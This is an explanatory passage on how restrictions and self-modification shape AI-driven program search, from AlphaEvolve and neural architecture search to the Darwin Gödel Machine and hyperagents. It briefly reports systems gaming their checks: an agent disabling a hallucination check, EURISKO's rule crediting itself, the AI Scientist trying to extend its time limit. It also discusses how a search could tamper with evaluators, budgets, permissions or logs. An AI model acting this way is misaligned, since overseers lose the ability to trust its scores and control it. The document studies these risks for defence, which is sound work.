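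Neither paper measures how many discoveries a restriction prevents. To measure this, researchers have to change the search space and compare the results.

### When every method stops at the same score

Gideoni and colleagues made such a change to a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from the origin. The task is to find a function that makes the product of these two distances as small as possible.

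Earlier mathematicians built their function from four standard pieces, which left three numbers to choose, and reached a product of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family of functions and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

The researchers then allowed eight pieces instead of four and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget each, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation therefore improved the result about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had. The new family includes every function in the old one, since a program can set the extra coefficients to zero.

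The search could in principle write any Python program, but the evaluator accepted only three numbers from each program, and no three numbers could do much better than 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues call this a "confined" form of open-endedness because people still design the part of the problem that matters most.

Tighter restrictions were also tested on three other problems. One was packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Good packings reach about 2.636 and include circles with a radius of about 0.13. Limiting each radius to 0.1 rules out these packings, because the sum can't exceed 26 × 0.1 = 2.6. All three methods stopped at 2.514. On a problem about step functions, where higher scores are better, a limit of ten steps lowered the best score from about 0.896 to 0.868.

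The researchers chose these limits to show that a ceiling can exist, so the results don't tell us how often ordinary restrictions create one.

Researchers in neural architecture search had seen a similar pattern before language models wrote the candidates. In 2019, the most popular spaces let the search design a small "cell", while people fixed how copies of the cell formed the whole network. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they compared eight networks it found with eight drawn at random from the same space, and trained both groups the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random networks were more accurate on average. The largest gain from searching was 2.9%.

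When 214 random networks from one popular search space were trained, the worst had an accuracy of 96.18% and the best 97.56%. The space contains about 10^18 networks, so a huge number of candidates doesn't guarantee much variety in performance.

To find out what made the networks found by search good, Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with a deliberately inferior set. Average accuracy changed by only 0.18 percentage points, whereas switching between the simplest and most advanced training procedures changed it by more than three points. The training procedure and the structure that people had fixed mattered more than anything the search could choose.

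A search space in which almost any choice works suits someone who needs a reliable network, but not someone hoping for a discovery. Searching made a large difference in the much broader einspace grammar, though the best earlier search methods still found more accurate networks.

### A freer agent

Developers can also relax the procedure that the search follows. *CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists who have data to process but may not be programmers. In each round, a language-model agent can inspect the data, install software, write and run several versions of an algorithm, and look at pictures of the results. Systems such as OpenEvolve repeat a fixed series of steps instead.

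One task was to line up pairs of blurry X-ray images, some only 10 pixels across, after the microscope had shifted. The researchers set aside 10% of the 809 pairs for a final test. CVEvolve's best algorithm misjudged the shift by 0.12 pixels on average, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve's best and 0.50 for one from ERA, which uses a language model to guide a tree search.

Freedom may explain part of this gap, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of other differences. CVEvolve's agent could search the web for methods and view images. It had 20 rounds with many steps in each, while OpenEvolve ran for 500 iterations and ERA for 300. The researchers stopped OpenEvolve and ERA once their scores levelled off, so the comparison doesn't equalize the resources used. It also covers only one task. Du and colleagues call the flexible workflow "one likely contributor".

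The developers gave up some control in return. The agent wrote its own evaluation code from a plain-language description. Its file tools reject any path outside its workspace, but it can also run Python scripts, which can bypass that check. Du and colleagues therefore recommend running the whole system in a container.

### Where less freedom helped

Cheng and colleagues found that too much access can make a search less effective. When the task was to copy data between cloud regions, the model wasted attempts on simulator details if the prompt included them. It did better with a narrow interface consisting of the function it had to write and a few helper functions.

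Their advice on balancing experts across GPUs is less straightforward. With full access to PyTorch, a large library for machine learning, the search replaced custom code with ready-made functions and gained little speed. Cheng and colleagues suggest withholding such functions to push the search towards better algorithms. But their fastest program for this task depends on PyTorch. It sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag, using a few operations on whole arrays. With three GPUs and loads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first pass gives out 6, 5 and 4, and the second goes back the other way with 3, 2 and 1:

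- GPU 1: 6 + 1 = 7
- GPU 2: 5 + 2 = 7
- GPU 3: 4 + 3 = 7

The program took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for an AI company's private version. If a developer had withheld all of PyTorch, the search would not have found the faster program.

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes wanted one program that solves a problem at every size n. They got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve the best known solutions only for small n. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas, though they don't give figures for the difference.

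Withholding examples, or leaving simulator code out of a prompt, changes which programs the model is likely to write but doesn't remove any from the search space. It can therefore shrink the first bracket of the equation without adding to the second. Much of the evidence that restrictions help comes from changes like these, so it doesn't show that a developer can exclude programs without losing discoveries.

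The comparison between the restricted language Anvil and ordinary code tests the effect of excluding some programs from the search. Anvil programs managed cloud machines better than ordinary code in one region but slightly worse across several. The harder multi-region task may have needed something that Anvil can't express, or the unrestricted search may have done better by chance.

### Hints and starting programs

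A hint also leaves the search space unchanged, but it can have a large effect. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle-packing problem with its usual prompt, which suggests mixing circle sizes and putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs. With a prompt that only stated the problem, it did so in one of three runs.

With only six runs, the difference could be chance. If the prompts had no effect, all three runs with the hints would still be among the four successes one time in five. The same hints seemed to harm the two simple methods, whose results fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make.

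Cheng and colleagues found that hints could help or hinder a search. The scheduling search settled on poor designs when they suggested grouping transactions into batches, but it found a policy that was 30% faster without that suggestion. In the data-copying task, progress stopped after eight iterations with a general prompt. The score rose by 48% after they suggested sending the data along a shared tree of connections instead of a separate path to each destination. They recommend starting without hints and adding them only when the search gets stuck.

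The choice of starting program can also limit what a search discovers. One task was to reorder a table before a language model reads it row by row, so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text and the model can reuse earlier work. When the search started from a very simple program, it never produced a program that ordered the columns differently in each row. When it started from the best published program, it produced one that was three times as fast. But in the task of managing cloud machines, a simple starting program led to better results than a strong published one, which kept the search close to its own design.

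Starting from several different programs removes the need to guess which one is best. On the table task, runs that started only from the published program never scored above 0.74, while a run that started from a varied set of programs reached 0.7755.

Georgiev and colleagues report that an even smaller hint made a large difference. The problem is set in a q × q grid where lines wrap around at the edges, using a special arithmetic that works when q is the square of a prime. A Nikodym set is a set of points in this grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The goal is to make the set small.

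Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out around q log q of the q² points. The mathematicians then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later found several that left out the full number. For q = 10,201, the square of 101, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, ignoring constant factors.

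The hint drew on mathematicians' existing knowledge that such sets existed, though it contained no method. On an unsolved problem, nobody would know whether such a hint was true, and a wrong one could keep the search working towards something impossible. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve tries to get the most out of any advice it receives while keeping to the advice's general idea.

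### Who made the discovery?

If people choose the space, the hints and the starting program, they may have done most of the work before the search begins. CacheCraft's history makes it possible to estimate how much. Its policies choose which tokens to keep, based on signals such as how much attention each one receives. Poudel and colleagues redesigned the search four times:

| Version | What the researchers changed | Results discarded | Score |
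|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original design with five signals | 12% | 76.9 |
| 2 | New starting program | 12% | 83.0 |
| 3 | New starting program | 12% | 83.6 |
| 4 | Added information about the question | 12% | 85.5 |
| 5 | New signals, and tokens kept in groups | 83% | about 91.2 before the search |

When the score barely rose between versions 2 and 3, the researchers concluded that they had given the search the wrong signals and that more iterations wouldn't help. Version 4 then failed under heavier compression, scoring about 40 points below existing methods when 83% of the results were discarded.

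For version 5, they reviewed the research literature, assembled 17 possible signals, and borrowed the idea of keeping tokens in groups from an earlier method. None of the original five signals remained in the final policy, which gives each token this score:

score = 0.55 × recent attention + 0.30 × attention to its neighbours + 0.15 × highest attention from any one part of the model

The starting program already had this formula, with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The search adjusted the weights and added about 0.2 points to the score.

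Poudel and colleagues say that CacheCraft discovered the policy, but people found the formula and the search tuned it. They don't claim that the search could have found the policy from a very different starting program. The earlier searches helped by showing which designs had stopped improving. There is also some evidence that selection favoured the right signals. Among 621 programs from 13 runs, those that relied more on the three final signals tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (where 1 is a perfect match).

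Credit is harder to assign when a hint leads to a known idea. Cheng and colleagues report that a search for ways to balance experts "rediscovered" Hamilton's method, which the US Congress once used to divide seats among the states. Each state gets its proportional share rounded down, and the leftover seats go to the states with the largest remainders. If three experts' proportional shares of ten copies are 4.7, 3.3 and 2.0, they first get 4, 3 and 2, and the remaining copy goes to the first expert.

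The researchers present this as an example of a language model drawing on a distant field. But in their test of hints, the model arrived at Hamilton's method after they had suggested proportional allocation. The model may have made the connection to elections itself, but in that test the general approach came from the researchers.

People can also improve on what a search finds. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction that used complicated surfaces and was hard to analyse. The mathematicians used simpler surfaces instead, added a probabilistic argument, and got a smaller set than either AlphaEvolve's or the best one known before. They describe AlphaEvolve's version as a starting point for their own intuition. A developer who had allowed only constructions that people can easily analyse would have excluded AlphaEvolve's version.

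### Restrictions that remove only bad programs

A restriction excludes no useful discoveries if the developer would have rejected every program it removes. CacheCraft's check on the number of tokens removes only such programs, because a policy that keeps too many tokens fails at its task. The cap of 0.1 on a circle's radius, however, removes the best valid packings.

Some restrictions exclude useful discoveries for one application but not for another. Cheng and colleagues first asked for a transaction scheduler that a live database could use, so it had to work quickly and without knowing exactly which data each transaction would touch. Under these conditions, the search only matched the best published method, which the language model had probably seen in training. When the researchers dropped the conditions, the search found a new and better method. A live database can't use this method,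 so its owner lost nothing through the original restriction, but the owner of a database that collects transactions and runs them in batches would have missed a useful discovery.

Withholding test data can also help researchers avoid bad programs without ruling out good ones. In another of Du and colleagues' tasks, the algorithm had to find bright spots in an X-ray image. Its score on the image used for development rose almost to the maximum of 1, but on a second image that the agent never saw, the score peaked in round 5 and fell sharply after round 9. The researchers chose the program from round 5, which scored 0.788 on the second image, compared with 0.298 for the existing method. Because they used that image to choose the program, 0.788 is probably a little too high, but without the image they would have picked a much worse program.

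Ecoffet and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call selective discovery. The search should find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one, such as a controller that breaks the robot it runs on. They suggest a simple test in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without once driving a robot into a wall. An overly cautious filter would also block routes that pass safely near the wall. A crash in a simulator does no damage, so developers can allow crashes there and apply the strict rule only to the program they intend to use.

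Before a long search, developers can test whether a restriction rules out the best known solutions. For example, a good circle packing would show that a cap of 0.1 is too low. They can also loosen one restriction and repeat the search with the same budget, as Gideoni and colleagues did. If several different methods stop at the same score, that is a reason to try this. All three methods did so on a problem about the distances between 16 points, though their score of 12.88923 may be the true optimum.

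Checking that a search space contains known algorithms can't show whether it excludes ones that nobody has invented yet. In 2023, Lion's developers could have confirmed that their search space contained AdamW, but not that it excluded Muon, which was invented later.

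## What happens when the search can change its own restrictions?

Most of the searches described so far could change only the candidate program, while people fixed everything else. Other systems can also change some of the restrictions. From the least freedom to the most, a search may be able to alter:

1. only the candidate program
2. the list of primitives
3. the search space
4. the program that runs the search
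5. the evaluator

Before allowing the search to change one of its restrictions, a developer needs to know whether the change lets it produce programs that were impossible before or only makes some programs easier to find.

### New primitives from old ones

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that adds to its own list of primitives. Its tasks consist of a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as unsorted lists and the same lists in order. It repeats three steps:

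1. Search for short programs that solve the tasks.
2. Find fragments that recur across the solutions, and add the most useful ones to the primitives.
3. Train a neural network to predict which primitives a new task will need.

A fragment is useful if adding it makes the library and the solutions shorter in total. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. DreamCoder rewrites both in equivalent forms until they share a part that applies some operation to each item of a list. This part becomes a new primitive, which programmers call "map".

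Later primitives build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It then took under ten minutes to find a five-call program that sorts a list. The same program takes 32 calls in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

The original language could already express the sorting program. A new primitive defined from old ones never adds to what a language can express, because anyone can replace it with its definition. If double(x) means x + x, then double(double(3)) is (3 + 3) + (3 + 3). So any limit that applied to every combination of the old primitives, such as being unable to open a file, still applies.

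A new primitive changes which programs the search is likely to find. With b primitives available at each of d steps, there are about b^d programs to try, so ten primitives and six steps give a million programs. If an eleventh primitive shortens the solution to three steps, the search has only 11³ = 1,331 programs of that length to try. But a six-step solution that can't use the new primitive is now one of 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, so it is harder to find than before. Primitives learned from earlier solutions therefore favour programs that resemble those solutions.

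Learned primitives can also weaken a limit on program length. A program of 32 calls would exceed a limit like AutoML-Zero's 21 instructions for a prediction, but the same program rewritten with learned primitives as five calls would not. A developer who relies on a length limit should count the instructions after replacing each learned primitive with its definition.

*PACE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code evolution. Ordinary code evolution discards a low-scoring program along with any good parts. PACE stores useful parts as separate functions, which later programs can call even after the original program is discarded. A language model either extracts a function from a new best program or writes a different one after reading the task description and the most successful stored functions.

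PACE chooses which function to try next based on how often adding each one has improved a program. A function that helped in three of four trials has an estimated success rate of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, while an untried one starts at 50%. PACE draws a random value around each estimate, with more spread when there have been few trials, and picks the function with the highest value. Software then checks that the new program calls the chosen function, and ignores the trial if it doesn't.

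On a car-racing task, PACE's best program scored 98.9 in testing, against 84.2 for the best program from five other code-evolution methods. When Xie and colleagues chose functions at random instead of by each function's record, the average training score fell from 92.4 to 85.1. Each average covers only three runs, and scores varied between runs by about as much as this difference, so the benefit of using the records is uncertain.

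PACE's functions are ordinary code, so they don't have the built-in limits of DreamCoder's primitives. PACE also never deletes a function it has accepted. If an early high-scoring program exploits a gap in the evaluator, the exploit could become a stored function with an excellent record, because programs that call it would outscore their parents. A developer who repaired the evaluator would then have to remove the function as well as the programs that use the exploit.

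### Searching for a search space

Neural architecture search usually searches a space that people designed. *AutoSpace* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2021) used one search to choose the space and a second to find a network in it. It started with five basic operations, which can form 93,750 different cells. Choosing any of these cells for each of 21 layers gives about 10^104 possible networks.

The first search trained a large network that contained nine candidate cells side by side in every layer. Training also adjusted a score for each cell, and evolution replaced weak cells with altered copies of strong ones. The best cells in each layer then became the search space for the second search, which chose from the remaining 10^20 or so networks.

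The resulting network classified 75.8% of test images correctly. A search in a hand-designed space reached 74.9%. An evolutionary search of the full space reached only 73.7%, although that space contains every network in the smaller one that AutoSpace chose. The full-space search used a different method, which may partly explain its lower accuracy. The other two results came from the same method, so the automatically chosen space seems better than the hand-designed one.

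AutoSpace can only narrow the space it starts with. It can't add a sixth operation, so anything people left out at the beginning stays out. Zhou and colleagues also influenced which cells it kept by requiring new cells, for the first half of the process, to resemble a design already known to work well. This reduced the processor time needed to choose the space from 5,000 hours to 960.

A language model can now build the search space. In Gan and colleagues' search for recommendation algorithms, a model reads the starting program and proposes primitives and rules for combining them. A second model reviews the proposals. In one case it rejected a new component that affected only the evaluation, because training would never have adjusted it. Ordinary software then checks that each primitive changes only permitted parts of the code. Researchers still decide which parts may change and how to train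 and test the resulting algorithms.

A paper's title can exaggerate how much its system changes the search space. *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli, 2025) describes a method that groups similar networks so that a search can dismiss poor groups early. The method learns the order in which to explore the networks, but the set of possible networks stays the same.

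### Programs that rewrite the search

In 1983, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described EURISKO, a program that made discoveries by following rules of thumb and could also write new rules. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that after other rules discovered something, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. It could do this because the rules could edit the records that determined their worth.

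In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried self-improvement with a language model in a system called STOP. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts the model for better versions of other programs. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code. It scores each new improver by the quality of the programs it produces and leaves the language model unchanged.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The machine could even rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and test each change on programming tasks instead.

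Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives it instructions and tools. Each round has four steps:

1. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The system examines records of the agent's earlier attempts and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent makes the change to its own code.
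4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run. One useful change let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another had it try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The evolved code also raised the SWE-bench success rate of a newer language model, which the search had not used, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

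The agents could not change the archive, the selection of parents or the language model. Zhang and colleagues ran them in sandboxes with time limits and recorded every change. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment on reducing false statements, one agent raised its score by disabling the check instead of solving the problem.

### What the newer systems can change

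The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on agents getting better at rewriting themselves as they get better at programming. The same link doesn't hold for other skills, since an agent that learns to judge scientific papers doesn't necessarily learn to write better code. People also designed the step that proposes improvements for programming, and the agents couldn't change it.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. The rewriting part starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. During the searches, hyperagents added a record of past scores, a memory for lessons learned, and a test for one-sided answers. One agent was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the test revealed this, a correction raised its accuracy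 to 63%.

The hyperagents were 71% accurate at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, measured on papers held back for the final test. The starting program scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after the researchers adapted it to the task by hand. The difference was not statistically significant, so the hyperagents may only have matched the hand-adapted version, though without the manual work.

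A stronger result comes from moving hyperagents to a new task, grading mathematical proofs. The researchers froze the rewriting part and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds. The original version achieved nothing in a typical run, while versions that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot control produced graders with 63% accuracy. Moving only the rewriting part worked almost as well, at 62%, but moving only the task-solving part gave 10%. The search had therefore improved its method of making improvements, and the improved method also worked on a new task.

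*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents and a similar system, Gödel Agent, as "fully open-ended". For hyperagents, at least, this is an overstatement. They can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of rounds, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. In the main experiments, they also couldn't change how the system selects parents.

In a further experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite how parents were selected. The average test score was 0.43 with random selection, 0.49 when hyperagents could rewrite the selection method, and 0.53 with the researchers' fixed rule. These differences were not statistically significant either, but they don't suggest that keeping parent selection fixed had held the search back.

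Other recent systems differ in what they change and how they choose the changes. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on comparisons between several agents that attempted the same task, rather than on one agent's latest failure. Dream-RSI, described in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, improves its exploration strategy but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

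### Is a fixed outer layer enough?

One answer to self-modification is to let a system rewrite anything except an outer layer that people control. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. But as the same lead author and her co-authors note in *Hyperagents*, every real system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware. Saying that a system has a fixed outer layer therefore means little until the developer lists what the layer contains. It needs at least four things:

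| Part of the outer layer | What could happen if the search controlled it | How the hyperagent experiments protected it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and test data | A program gives itself a high score | Both stayed outside the editable code |
| Budget | The search extends its own run | A fixed number of rounds, with a time limit on each |
| Permissions | A program gains access to other files or the internet | Containers with a restricted workspace and no general internet access |
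| Log | A program erases the record of what it did | The researchers recorded every prompt, tool call, code change and result |

The hyperagents' limit on rounds didn't cap the total computation, because an evolved agent could call the language model more often within a round. A developer who wants to limit cost has to count those calls or their price. The budget also has to be kept where the program can't change it, unlike the time limit that the AI Scientist tried to extend.

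The hyperagents' own records of scores and lessons can't replace the developer's log, because an agent can rewrite its records by mistake or because a rewrite leads to a higher score. EURISKO had this weakness, since its rules could alter the list of credits for discoveries.

Even a complete outer layer can't make up for an incomplete evaluator. For example, a coding agent might copy every file before editing it. A new version skips the copies, finishes more tasks in the time allowed and scores one point higher. It stays within its budget and permissions, the log is accurate, and the evaluator measures what the developer specified. The new version then becomes a parent, and its descendants also edit files without copying them. The missing copies may not matter until the agent damages a real project and someone needs to restore it.

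In an ordinary search, a flaw like this affects one program and the programs derived from it. In a self-modifying search, the flawed agent also writes the next agents, so the flaw can affect how they work as well as what they contain. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations. Their archive records which agent produced which, so once developers notice a flaw, they can trace it to its origin and return to an earlier version.

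A Gödel machine's proofs would not remove this problem. If its measure of success does not include backups, the machine could correctly prove that skipping them is an improvement.

A fixed evaluator may also limit progress. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the hyperagents stopped improving partly because the tasks never changed, and they propose letting future systems generate new tasks or change how they are evaluated. But a search that sets its own tasks can raise its score by making them easier. Developers could let the search propose practice tasks and still compare agents on a separate test that it can't read or change.

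People also need to be able to revise the outer layer, because they will find gaps in it. After correcting the evaluator, they have to rescore every agent in the archive. Otherwise the search will keep using the old scores to choose which agents write new agents.
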